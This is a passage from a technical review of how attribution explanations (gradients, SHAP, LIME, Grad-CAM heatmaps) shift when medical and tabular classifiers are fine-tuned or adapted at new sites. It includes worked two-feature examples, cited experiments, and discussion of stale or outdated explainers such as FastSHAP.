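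Let θ1 and θ2 be the weights before and after the update, γ the strength of the weight decay, and L the fastest rate at which the old model's loss (its training error) can change as a record changes. Meyer and colleagues prove that

‖θ2 − θ1‖ ≤ √(L·d/γ) + C

The old weights minimised the loss on the old records, and moving to the new records raises that loss by at most L·d. Because of weight decay, the loss curves upwards around its new minimum, so weights at a distance r from that minimum have a loss at least γr² higher. The distance from the old weights to the new minimum is therefore at most the square root of their excess loss divided by γ, √(excess loss/γ). The constant C allows for the model fitting one dataset better than the other.

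The proof assumes that the loss is quadratic near the minimum and that the minimum is unique and training always finds it. Without weight decay, the minimum is not unique for the records in which x1 equals x2, because every pair of weights with the right sum fits them equally well.

Meyer and colleagues expect C to be small in practice, but it grows as γ shrinks, because C equals √(d/γ), where d is the difference between the two minimum losses. When γ is 0.001, a difference of only 0.01 makes C about 3.2, which is twice the distance the weights moved in one of their experiments at that setting.

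The next step relates the weights to the gradients. Averaged over records,

E‖∇f(x; θ1) − ∇f(x; θ2)‖ ≤ K·‖θ2 − θ1‖

where K is the average rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in a straight line from θ1 to θ2. In the two-feature example, the gradient is simply the pair of weights, so K is 1. Moving from (2, 0) to (1, 1) changes both the weights and the gradient by √2, or about 1.41.

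For a network with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, Meyer and colleagues show that

K ≤ E‖θ‖ + β·E[P(θ)]

Here P is the path norm, which grows with the products of the weights along each route from an input to the output. β is the maximum curvature of the activation function, which each unit in the network applies to its combined input. Smaller weights and a smoother activation function therefore both lower the limit. ReLU, a very common activation function, replaces negative values with zero. This gives it a sharp corner at zero, so the formula does not cover it. Softplus is a smooth alternative that rounds off this corner, and a lower β rounds it more.

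These results are upper limits on how much the gradients change on average. A low limit guarantees a small change, but the change can also be small when the limit is high. Meyer and colleagues intend the limits as a guide to what should help, not as numerical predictions. The limits also don't show whether the model uses the right inputs. For example, weight decay strong enough to push every weight almost to zero would make the gradients very stable, but the classifier would be useless.

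### What happened in experiments

Meyer and colleagues tested these ideas on three numerical datasets. The WHO task (2,928 records) was to predict whether a country's life expectancy was above the global median. HELOC (9,871 records) concerned loan decisions, and Adult (32,561 records) concerned whether a person earned more than $50,000. For WHO, they trained the old version of the model on data from before 2012 and the new version on data from all years. For the other two datasets, they trained the new version on the original training records with random noise added.

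The new network started from the old network's trained weights in the fine-tuning experiments, and from the same random weights the old network had started with in the retraining experiments. The table shows the WHO results, averaged over ten trials. The changes are distances between the old and new versions. The softplus networks used a weight decay of 0.001.

| Network | Weight change, fine-tuned | Gradient change, fine-tuned | Test accuracy, fine-tuned | Weight change, retrained | Gradient change, retrained |
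|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 1.69 | 0.201 | 92.8% | 3.97 | 0.295 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.001 | 1.53 | 0.122 | 92.9% | 3.50 | 0.150 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.010 | 92.7% | 1.79 | 0.003 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 1.37 | 0.096 | 93.2% | 2.60 | 0.102 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 1.23 | 0.070 | 91.8% | 1.97 | 0.076 |

After fine-tuning, test accuracy varied by only 1.4 percentage points between settings, but the gradient change varied by a factor of 20. A developer who chose between these settings on accuracy alone could not have known how much the explanations would change. Weight decay had a clear effect, but the effect of softplus was less certain because the results of individual trials overlapped.

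Some of the improvement from weight decay may reflect smaller gradients, because weight decay tends to flatten the model and two small gradients can't be far apart. The retraining results support this. Raising the weight decay from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the gradient change by a factor of 50, but the share of records that kept the same top features with the same signs rose only from 0.18 to 0.30.

Retraining moved the weights much further than fine-tuning did. With a weight decay of 0.001, retraining moved them 2.3 times as far but changed the gradients only 23% more. With a weight decay of 0.01, retraining changed the gradients less than fine-tuning did. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor measure of how much the explanations differ. The two experiments aren't fully comparable, though, because Meyer and colleagues trained the original networks for 4,000 epochs in the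 WHO fine-tuning experiment and only 80 in the retraining one.

They also compared each record's five most important features before and after retraining, using several explanation methods. In the next table, "shared" is the average fraction of the top five features that stayed in the top five with the same sign, and "identical" is the fraction of records for which all five did. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of a record. All the networks used ReLU and a weight decay of 0.001.

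| Method | WHO, shared | WHO, identical | HELOC, shared | HELOC, identical | Adult, shared | Adult, identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.32 |

With LIME or SHAP, HELOC applicants would have kept about two-thirds of their top five reasons on average, but fewer than one in ten would have kept all five. The Adult figures are higher partly because that dataset has only six features, so the top five can't change much.

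SmoothGrad was by far the most stable method, probably because averaging evens out small differences between the models, but its stability doesn't make it the most faithful. LIME relies on random samples, and Meyer and colleagues attribute most of its instability to the number of samples they used. Running LIME twice on the same model would presumably produce some of the measured change, and a site can do this to find out how much.

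The theory does not apply to models made of decision trees, which gave mixed results. In retraining experiments on HELOC, random forests, which average many trees, generally had more stable explanations than single trees. With XGBoost, which adds trees one after another, stronger regularisation (a penalty on complexity) made SHAP explanations more stable but had no consistent effect on LIME explanations.

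None of these experiments tested a move from one site to another. The WHO shift was mild because the new training set added later records to all the old ones. Meyer and colleagues leave geographic shifts to future work. A hospital that fine-tunes only on its own patients' data could easily see larger changes.

### Ways to limit the change

Meyer and colleagues advise developers to fine-tune rather than retrain, to use as much weight decay as accuracy allows, and to choose softplus with a low β as the activation function. In their retraining experiments on HELOC, lower learning rates (smaller training steps), larger batches of records and fewer epochs for the original model also kept the explanations closer together. The vendor has usually already chosen the activation function, but a hospital that fine-tunes a bought model can often choose the learning rate and the number of epochs. It can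 also track the explanations during training, as *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) does on a fixed set of records.

Weight decay can move a model away from its old explanations. In the two-feature example, it moved the weights from (2, 0) to (1, 1).

Another option is to train fewer layers. Suppose the last layer of a network computes the score from internal features hₖ with weights vₖ:

f(x) = Σvₖ·hₖ(x), so ∇f(x) = Σvₖ·∇hₖ(x)

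Training only the last layer changes the vₖ but not the ∇hₖ, so the new gradient map is a different mixture of the same feature maps. Training only an early layer keeps the vₖ and changes how the inputs produce the features. Either choice limits how the explanation can change, but the change can still be large. The two-feature classifier's attributions changed completely even though it has only one layer.

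The best layer to train for accuracy depends on how the new site's data differ. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned different parts of an image model on Camelyon17, a collection of medical images from several hospitals. Accuracy on the new data was 86.2% without fine-tuning, 92.3% when they trained every layer, 90.1% when they trained only the last layer, and 95.6% when they trained only the first. They think the first layer mattered most because lighting differed between the hospitals. They did not measure explanations, so we can't tell from this experiment whether training only the first layer also changed the attributions least.

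*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) limits the internal features instead of the layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal state as a small number of active features, which people can often interpret. The method penalises features that were inactive in the original model, but lets training change the strength of those already active. In the two-feature example, a comparable penalty would let the model change how much it relies on the laboratory value but discourage it from starting to use the care-pathway marker.

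The most direct approach is to penalise changes in the explanation itself. Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues (2020), in *Remembering for the Right Reasons*, did this for image classifiers that learn new classes in stages. After each stage, they stored some of the training images along with the model's explanation maps. During later stages, they added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = E‖φ(f_θ, x) − s‖₁

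where s is the stored map for image x, φ(f_θ, x) is the map from the current model, and the norm adds up the absolute differences between them. The explanation method has to be differentiable so that training can follow the penalty's gradient, which rules out methods such as LIME that treat the model as a black box. The storage cost is small, since a GradCAM map for one of their networks took up only 196 bytes. A hospital without access to the vendor's original records could instead store the maps that the old version produces for its own patients.

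In the two-feature example, suppose the gradient serves as the explanation. The stored explanation is (2, 0), so the penalty is μ(|w1 − 2| + |w2|), where μ sets its strength. Suppose also that fitting the labels keeps the sum of the weights at 2, and that training uses weight decay of strength γ. If μ equals γ, the weights settle at (1.5, 0.5). If μ is at least 2γ, they stay at (2, 0).

Ebrahimi and colleagues found that the penalty also helped the models remember earlier classes. Accuracy rose by 2–4% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and by 3–6% on a 100-class subset of the larger ImageNet. They also tested the maps' plausibility, though not their faithfulness, by checking how often the peak fell on the bird in bird photographs. With the penalty, the share rose from 54.0% to 58.5% for a basic method that retrains on stored images, and from 72.7% to 74.2% for TOPIC, a more advanced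 method. With TOPIC, however, learning new species reduced the share for earlier ones by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.9 without the penalty.

Penalties of this kind can reduce accuracy. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.3 percentage points for its own method and between 1.00 and 2.40 for two others. Those penalties keep explanations consistent across image flips rather than model updates, so the figures are only a rough guide to the loss to expect in fine-tuning.

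### When the old reasons are wrong for the new site

Ebrahimi and colleagues' method stores whatever maps the old model produces, although they call these maps "the right reasons". If the old model relied on the wrong inputs, or on inputs that mean something different at the new site, the penalty will preserve the mistake.

Suppose the local hospital does have patients like B, and the weights (1, 1) fit their outcomes better than (2, 0). A strong penalty would still hold the model near (2, 0), so patient B would keep a 0.95 probability of having the condition, which would be wrong, with attributions of (3.0, 0). The explanation would be faithful because the model would use only the laboratory value. It would also be identical to the old explanation, so a check for changes in the explanation would find none.

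Lee and colleagues studied a case where fine-tuning ought to change the reasons for a model's predictions. In the original training data from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, hair colour was correlated with gender, so a model could use gender to predict hair colour. The new data had equal numbers of each combination of the two, which made gender useless as a clue. Fine-tuning should therefore reduce the model's reliance on gender, and a penalty that kept its explanations close to the old ones would probably hinder that change.

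However, the old reasons are sometimes better than the new ones. If the care-pathway marker is high only because doctors already suspect sepsis, a model that uses it is partly repeating their judgement, and would do well on local records only until the hospital changed its pathway. A penalty that kept the weights at (2, 0) would then keep the model from relying on this shortcut, even though the local labels gave no reason to prefer those weights.

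Matching explanations also do not guarantee that two models make their predictions for the same reasons. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned image networks to change their heatmaps radically while reducing accuracy by only about 1–2%. In a deep network, a penalty on the explanations might likewise change the heatmaps more than it changes what the model depends on.

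It may be better to penalize changes in attributions only for some inputs. A hospital could penalize changes for inputs that should mean the same thing everywhere, such as a laboratory value measured with the same equipment, and allow changes for inputs that depend on local practice. Someone who knows both sites would have to sort the inputs into these two groups, since the labels often don't provide enough information to do so.

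## Measured changes in explanations after fine-tuning and adaptation

Meyer and colleagues used small networks and tables of numbers. Several studies from 2026 measured changes in explanations for larger networks that classify chest X-rays, microscope images of tissue, and text. Most measured how much the explanations changed, but not whether they were faithful before or after.

### Chest X-ray heatmaps before and after full fine-tuning

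In *When Fine-Tuning Changes the Evidence*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) studied how the heatmaps of three chest X-ray classifiers changed during training. A companion paper, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (2026), gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

The classifiers, DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3, are convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image, layer after layer. All three were already trained to recognise objects in ordinary photographs. Elangovan and Ting trained them to sort X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They trained only the layers on top of each network's body for the first ten epochs, then trained layers in the body as well for the next ten. They compared the heatmaps from epoch 8 with those from epoch 19. The AUC rose from about 0.97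 to over 0.99 between those epochs.

The analysis included only the 2,430 of 3,354 images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs. The predicted label for each of these images stayed the same, so a change in its heatmap can't come from a corrected mistake.

Elangovan and Ting drew the heatmaps with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two successors of GradCAM. Both methods add up the feature maps of a late layer. Grad-CAM++ gives each feature map one overall weight, while LayerCAM weights every position separately. To compare two heatmaps, they scaled each from 0 to 1, marked the region M where the map exceeds 0.2, and computed

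overlap = area of (M_old ∩ M_new) / area of (M_old ∪ M_new)

An overlap of 1 means the marked region did not change. If the two regions are equally large, an overlap of 0.777 means they share 87% of their area, and 0.383 means they share 55%. The table also gives the pixel-by-pixel correlation between the old and new heatmaps, computed without a threshold.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
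|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations with LayerCAM, followed by DenseNet201. These two switch places with Grad-CAM++, while ResNet50V2 comes last with both methods. Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody should call a network's explanations stable without naming the heatmap method. They recommend DenseNet201 where explanations matter, because its overlap was nearly the same with both methods.

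The correlations make that recommendation doubtful. For both heatmap methods, ranking the three networks by correlation reverses their ranking by overlap. ResNet50V2 has the lowest overlap and the highest correlation, and DenseNet201 has the lowest correlation under Grad-CAM++. The ranking therefore depends on the measure of change at least as much as on the heatmap method.

Both measures can be correct for the same pair of maps. If the old and new heatmaps both exceed 0.2 over most of the image, their regions will overlap heavily even if the peaks have moved. If a heatmap shrinks around the same spot, the overlap falls. For example, a new region that lies inside the old one and is half as large gives an overlap of only 0.5. ResNet50V2's Grad-CAM++ maps became much more concentrated during fine-tuning, so shrinkage probably accounts for some of their low overlap.

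The average also hides large differences between diseases. For InceptionV3, the overlap on COVID-19 images was 0.720 with LayerCAM but 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. On lung opacity images, it was 0.767 with LayerCAM and 0.725 with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting gave rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis, with about 140 of the test images, counts for more than half of each average. With equal weights, InceptionV3's average overlap would be 0.768 with LayerCAM and 0.609 with Grad-CAM++, so the weighting did not create the gap between the two heatmap methods.

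On average, the centre of the heatmap moved by 9% to 14% of the image's diagonal, which is 13% to 20% of the width of a square image. Elangovan and Ting take this as a sign that the networks kept using the same part of the chest and reorganised the evidence within it. But the shift isn't obviously small, and the centre can stay almost still while the evidence moves, for example from both lungs to the space between them.

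A hospital with full access to a model could train it in the same two steps, top layers first and then the body. However, the "old" model in this experiment was a half-trained version already trained on the same X-rays, not a finished classifier from another hospital. A finished classifier already has features suited to X-rays, so fine-tuning might change its heatmaps less. Different equipment or patients could make them change more. The differences between networks are statistically significant across images, but a second training run might rank the networks differently.

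### Adapting tissue classifiers to new hospitals without labels

The benchmark by Bahumanya and colleagues does involve a change of hospital. It covers test-time adaptation, in which a deployed model adjusts itself to unlabelled images as they arrive. The method suits pathology departments, where expert labels are expensive.

Bahumanya and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise tumours in small patches of lymph-node tissue, then adapted them separately to each of five hospitals. For a second task, they trained classifiers to distinguish nine types of colorectal tissue and adapted them to images from an independent cohort. They tested sixteen adaptation methods, as well as no adaptation, on five networks. With five or seven repeats of each combination, this came to 2,958 runs.

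They measured explanation change with an index that averages six comparisons between the old and new maps:

index = [SSIM + cos + ρ′ + IoU + (1 − KL) + (1 − EMD)] / 6

- SSIM, or structural similarity, compares local patterns in the two maps.
- cos is the cosine similarity, which treats each map as one long list of numbers and measures the angle between the two lists.
- ρ′ is the rank correlation ρ between the pixels, rescaled to (ρ + 1)/2 so that it runs from 0 to 1.
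- IoU is the overlap between the top 20% of pixels in each map.
- KL measures how much the share of heat at each pixel differs.
- EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures how far the heat would have to move to turn one map into the other.

Bahumanya and colleagues scale KL and EMD to between 0 and 1. An index of 1 means no change, but lower values are harder to interpret. Two unrelated maps score well above 0 because a rank correlation of zero still contributes 0.5 to the ρ′ term, so an index of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the explanation stayed the same. The index also ignores the size of the attributions, because each map is first scaled to between 0 and 1. If an update halved every attribution in a map, the index would still be 1.

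The main explanation method was integrated gradients. The table shows the average index for each network across all seventeen conditions, and separately for three of the adaptation methods.

| Network | Type | All conditions | BN-Adapt | Tent | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | Convolutional | 0.806 | 0.479 | 0.482 | 0.776 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.898 | 0.633 | 0.895 | 0.839 |
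| Swin-T | Transformer | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Phikon-v2 | Pathology foundation model | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 |

The convolutional networks' explanations changed most, mainly because of what each method could adjust. Convolutional networks of this kind contain batch-normalisation layers throughout, which subtract a stored average from each feature and divide the result by a stored spread. BN-Adapt replaces these stored values with those of the local images. If a feature has the value 6, and the stored average and spread are 4 and 2, the layer outputs (6 − 4)/2 = 1. If the local average is 6, the layer outputs 0 instead, and the feature drops out of the next layer's calculation. The explanation can therefore change completely even though the image and the learned weights are the same.

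Tent adjusts a learned scale and offset in the same layers to make the predictions more confident. CoTTA keeps training on the incoming images, using a slowly changing copy of the model as a teacher.

Bahumanya and colleagues froze almost everything in the transformers except the last normalisation layers and the final layer, and did the same with Phikon-v2. Transformers divide an image into patches and combine information between them. They normally use a type of normalisation without stored averages, so BN-Adapt probably had nothing to replace, which would explain its perfect 1.000. The gap between 0.806 and 0.999 is therefore weak evidence that transformers have inherently steadier explanations. A hospital that trained all of a transformer's weights could see much larger changes.

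The overall averages also understate how much the convolutional networks' explanations changed, because they include four conditions that do not alter the network and so always score 1.000. Without these conditions, the average falls to 0.746 for EfficientNet-B3 and 0.867 for ResNet-50.

Explanations changed more with more adaptation. When Bahumanya and colleagues increased Tent's training steps per batch from one to eight, the index fell from 0.890 to 0.864. Explanations also changed more on the nine-class task, where the index for CoTTA was 0.868, than on the tumour task, where it was 0.907.

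No adaptation method raised the AUC by more than 0.001 on average, and BN-Adapt lowered it by 0.016. There is therefore little evidence that the new explanations reflect evidence better suited to the new hospitals. Fine-tuning with local labels usually improves performance more, which might make a large change in explanations easier to justify.

Bahumanya and colleagues also ranked the methods using maps from GradCAM and Grad-CAM++. These rankings correlated with the one from integrated gradients at 0.56 and 0.59. However, the four conditions that leave the network untouched tie for first place in every ranking, and those ties alone would produce a correlation of about 0.55 even if the other thirteen conditions were in random order. For the methods that do change the network, the correlations therefore give little support to Bahumanya and colleagues' conclusion that the ranking is not an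 artefact of one explanation method. Elangovan and Ting's results suggest that the choice of heatmap could matter.

### An unchanged map beside a changed prediction

With T3A, the index stayed at 1.000 while the AUC fell by 0.134. T3A changes only the class templates in the network's last layer, building new ones from the features of local images that the model has classified confidently.

Bahumanya and colleagues explain that the maps can stay the same because the body of the network does not change. This explanation is incomplete because the gradient of a score also depends on the last layer. A map computed for T3A's new score should therefore differ at least slightly from the old one. The index was exactly 1.000 on all five networks, which suggests that the software computed the maps from the original network, with its original last layer, while the new templates produced the predictions.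 This is an inference from the figures, and Bahumanya and colleagues do not report it.

If the inference is right, T3A's maps are a mismatch in the strict sense. Although the software recomputed them after the update, they are also stale, because they describe how an earlier version reached its prediction. The same is true for patient B when the hospital's screen shows (3.0, 0) beside a score of −0.5.

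The map may still correctly show which tissue the network's features respond to, but a pathologist who sees it beside a label will take it as the explanation of that label. The old map would remain a correct explanation of the label if the new templates only made one class more likely by the same amount for every image, as a change of threshold does. That can't be the main effect, because such a shift doesn't alter the AUC of a two-class task.

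A tester could check the inference with the additivity test, by comparing the sum of the values in T3A's map with T3A's own score minus its score at the baseline. A large difference would show that the map belongs to another version of the model, but, as with patient A, a small difference would not prove that it belongs to this one.

Four conditions reached an index of 1.000, but the
value means something different for each. With no adaptation, the unchanged map is correct. SICL only rescales the model's confidence, and its AUC did not change, so the old map probably still describes the evidence for the label. LAME adjusts the probabilities for each image to agree with those for similar images. Its predictions for one patient therefore depend partly on images of other patients, and a heatmap of a single image cannot fully explain them.

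### Stable explanations with unreliable probabilities

The same benchmark measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to the predicted class for each of 100 images but only 70 predictions are correct, the gap is 0.2. The expected calibration error averages such gaps over all levels of confidence. With T3A, this error rose by 0.199 on average.

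Bahumanya and colleagues call a run a silent calibration failure if the AUC changed by less than 0.02 while the calibration error rose by more than 0.05. They found 54 such failures. Each method had 174 runs, and LAME failed this way in 31 of them (18%) and T3A in 20 (11%). A hospital that monitored only the AUC and the heatmaps would have missed all 51 of the LAME and T3A failures.

These failures do not necessarily mean that the explanations were false. If an update doubled every score of a two-class model whose labels switch at a score of zero, the probabilities would become too extreme, but the labels and the relative contribution of each pixel would stay the same, so an unchanged heatmap would be correct. The failures are still a reason not to treat a stable heatmap as a sign that the rest of the output is reliable. Across all the runs, the correlation between the index and the change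 in calibration error was only 0.089 after adjusting for the change in AUC.

Bahumanya and colleagues ran insertion and deletion tests, which measure faithfulness. They state that the maps remained usable after adaptation, but give no figures for the tests. They used small image patches, whereas pathologists usually work with whole slides. They also did not test whether the changed maps affected anyone's diagnosis.

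### Word attributions from one epoch to the next

*Reasoning Stabilization Point*, by Sahil Dhayalkar of Arizona State University, tracks explanations throughout fine-tuning rather than only at the start and end. Dhayalkar trained two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs on two tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. After every epoch, he computed word attributions for the same 500 texts.

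Let a_t(x) be the attributions for text x after epoch t, with minus signs removed and the values scaled to sum to 1. The change at epoch t is

D_t = average over x of [1 − ρ(a_t(x), a_{t−1}(x))]

where ρ is the rank correlation. The stabilisation point is the first epoch t for which

(D_t + D_{t+1})/2 ≤ median(D₂, D₃, D₄, D₅)

It is the first epoch at which the average of two successive changes is no larger than the typical change in that training run. The formula removes minus signs, so a word that goes from supporting a label to opposing it equally strongly produces no measured change.

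The stabilisation point came at epoch 3 in every run, across both models, both tasks and three random seeds. Accuracy at that epoch was between 0.2 and 1.0 percentage points below its peak. Dhayalkar concludes that explanations settle early, either before accuracy levels off or at the same time.

The regularity is less informative than it looks, because with five epochs and these settings, any run in which the change shrinks at every epoch must have its stabilisation point at epoch 3. Suppose the changes are 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Their median is the average of the middle two, 0.15. The first pair averages 0.30, which is too high, and the second pair (0.20 and 0.10) averages exactly the median, so the stabilisation point is epoch 3. If the changes are instead 0.40, 0.39, 0.38 and 0.37, they barely shrink, but the second pair again averages exactly the median, 0.385, and the stabilisation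 point is still epoch 3.

Calculating the threshold also requires the changes from the whole run, so a hospital could use it afterwards to choose between saved versions, but not to decide when to stop training.

In a second experiment, Dhayalkar planted a shortcut by adding a marker word, correlated with the correct label, to about 80% of the training texts but none of the validation texts. The share of attribution on the marker peaked near epoch 3, while validation accuracy still looked competitive. Accuracy at that epoch was 1.7 to 4.6 points lower than in the runs without the marker, but someone with only one training run could not have made that comparison.

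This result counts against using the stabilisation point to choose a version. Doing so would select epoch 3, about when the models relied most on the shortcut. Steady attributions can mean that a model consistently relies on the wrong evidence. The problem could be worse at a real hospital, because the shortcut would probably appear in the validation records too and might raise the measured accuracy. Tracking the share of attribution on one suspect input, as Dhayalkar did with the marker, looks more useful than the overall measure, but someone has to know which input to suspect.

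The work is preliminary, and the manuscript was under review. It includes an untested suggestion that stopping near the stabilisation point can make a model more robust to unfamiliar texts, and a note left in the draft proposes removing that claim.

### Measurements of faithfulness

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have measured faithfulness before and after fine-tuning on one site's labelled records. The closest studies each lack part of that design.

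Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, measured faithfulness but kept the models fixed after training. They trained BERT, a language model, on texts from one period and tested it on texts from that period and two later ones. They used six datasets of news, fact-checks and customer reviews, and eight attribution methods. For each method they computed sufficiency and comprehensiveness, rescaled so that higher is better for both, and divided the scores by those for a random ranking of the words.

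On later texts, faithfulness rose for some explanation methods and fell for others, although the researchers had expected it to fall along with accuracy. Attention weights multiplied by their gradients did best overall, scoring more than 2.16 times as high as random order in every period on Yelp reviews. LIME failed to beat random order, although it had done so easily in DeYoung and colleagues' tests on film reviews. A method's good faithfulness score on one model and dataset is therefore weak evidence that it will be faithful on another.

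The results of Zhao and colleagues also complicate comparisons before and after an update, because faithfulness scores can change when only the records change. A hospital that tested the old version on the vendor's records and the new version on its own records could not tell how much of any difference in scores came from the update. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) found a similar problem with heatmaps, which shifted between hospitals in no consistent direction even though the X-ray models were unchanged.

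*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compares the faithfulness of explanation maps from a vision transformer and from what appears to be a further-trained version of the same network, but it uses photographs of animals and buildings and involves no change of site. In an insertion test on 2,000 images, the area under the curve exceeded that for a random pixel order by 0.20 for the original network and 0.32 for the other version, which suggests that further training made the maps more faithful.

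But the insertion test adds up the probabilities of the predicted class, so a more confident model also scores higher. If every probability along the curves rose by 60%, the difference would go from 0.20 to 0.32 even if the maps ranked the pixels in the same order. The study also divides each image's area by the model's confidence in the complete image, which removes this effect. A hospital comparing two versions would need the same correction, because fine-tuning often changes a model's confidence as well as its accuracy.

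## Explainers that are stored or trained separately from the classifier

In most of these experiments, the researchers recomputed the explanations from the updated model. A mismatch can arise most directly when a site updates its classifier but not its explainer, because the explainer still describes the old model.

### Parts that an update can leave behind

The simplest case is a saved explanation. A hospital might compute explanations overnight and store them with its patients' records. If it then updates the classifier and reruns only the predictions, a patient's record could show a new negative label beside the reasons for the old positive one.

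Explanations based on Shapley values have more parts that can go out of date. The Shapley value of an input is the average change in the output when the software reveals that input, taken over every order in which it could reveal the inputs. Let v(S) be the score when the software reveals only the inputs in S. With two inputs,

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

For patient A and the fine-tuned version, with hidden inputs set to their baseline of zero, this gives ½(1.5 − 0) + ½(3.0 − 1.5) = 1.5.

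Most classifiers can't take a record with missing inputs, so the software either fills the gaps with fixed baseline values or averages the output over values from a set of background records. If a hospital keeps the vendor's background records after fine-tuning, the explanations still describe the new model, but they compare each patient with the vendor's average patient. Suppose the local averages are 1.0 for the laboratory value and 1.5 for the marker. Patient A's attributions are then (0.5, 0) against local patients and (1.5, 1.5) against the vendor's. Both pairs are correct, but the second is misleading if the software labels it as a comparison with other patients at this hospital.

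A third option is a surrogate, a second model that learns to predict the classifier's output from records with some inputs hidden. The best surrogate returns the classifier's average output among records that share the visible values, so it depends on the patients as well as the classifier. At a hospital where x1 always equals x2, either input alone determines patient A's score, so a surrogate trained there gives attributions of (1.5, 1.5) even for the old classifier, which ignores the marker. If the inputs were independent among the vendor's patients, the vendor's surrogate gives (3.0, 0) for the same classifier. A surrogate can therefore be out of date at a new site even before the classifier is fine-tuned.

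The last part is a network that predicts the attributions directly.

### How FastSHAP produces an explanation

The exact Shapley values for d inputs require the output for every subset of them, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra input. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained a network to output all the Shapley values for a record in one step. They did not need correct Shapley values to train it. Instead, they repeatedly drew a record x, a class and a subset S of the inputs, and minimised

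loss = E[(v(S) − v(∅) − Σφᵢ(x))²], where the sum covers the inputs in S

The explainer has to predict how much the classifier's output rises when the software reveals a given subset of the inputs. If the attributions also sum to the correct total, the explainer with the lowest possible loss returns the exact Shapley values.

The classifier enters this loss only through v. Once trained, the explainer takes only the record and the class as input, so fine-tuning the classifier cannot change the explainer's raw output.

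A normalisation step then corrects the total:

φᵢ ← φᵢ + (1/d)·[v(all inputs) − v(∅) − Σφⱼ]

The term in brackets is the gap between the required sum and the sum of the raw attributions, and each input receives an equal share of it. (The main text and the algorithm give the correction a plus sign, but an appendix prints a minus sign, which would double the gap.) Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction never moves the attributions further from the true Shapley values. On US census data, using it both during and after training cut the average error from 0.050 to 0.023. They did not use it for images.

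### What an outdated explainer returns

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes the two-feature classifier but keeps an explainer that learned the old version perfectly. The normalisation step may read the old surrogate or the new classifier, depending on how the hospital's software connects them. The table adds patient C, who has an average laboratory value and a marker of 2. Hidden inputs take their baseline values.

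| Patient | New score | Old explainer, normalised to the old surrogate | Old explainer, normalised to the new classifier | Correct attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1.5, 1.5) | 3.0 | (3.0, 0) | (3.0, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| B (1.5, −2) | −0.5 | (3.0, 0) | (1.25, −1.75) | (1.5, −2) |
| C (0, 2) | 2.0 | (0, 0) | (1.0, 1.0) | (0, 2.0) |

For patient A, both versions give a score of 3.0, so there is no shortfall to correct. The explainer returns (3.0, 0), which is wrong but passes the additivity test.

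Normalising to the new classifier works well for patient B. The shortfall is −0.5 − 3.0 = −3.5, and half of it goes to each input, which brings the attributions close to the correct ones. For patient C, the shortfall of 2.0 comes entirely from the marker, but the laboratory value receives half. The screen would then wrongly give an average laboratory result as a reason for the positive prediction, an error that the raw output of (0, 0) did not contain. The normalised attributions are still closer to the correct ones than the raw output is, as the proof requires.

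Normalisation also hides evidence of a problem, because it always makes the attributions sum to the required total, so an additivity test of the final output can't fail. The shortfall before normalisation, −3.5 for patient B and 2.0 for patient C, is more informative, and the software has to compute it anyway. Even an up-to-date explainer has some shortfall, so a site would need to know the usual size of that shortfall.

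Normalisation can even make correct attributions wrong. In the earlier example where fine-tuning only added 0.5 to every score, patient A's attributions should stay at (3.0, 0). If the software has stored the old baseline score of 0 instead of recomputing it as 0.5, it calculates a shortfall of 3.5 − 0 − 3.0 = 0.5 and returns (3.25, 0.25), which gives the marker credit although the model ignores it.

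FastSHAP's own training loss does detect the mismatch for patient A. It gives the same result here as infidelity with one input reset at a time: 2.25 for the old explainer and zero for the correct attributions. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, prove that this loss limits the explainer's average error:

average error ≤ √(2H·(loss − lowest loss)), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1)

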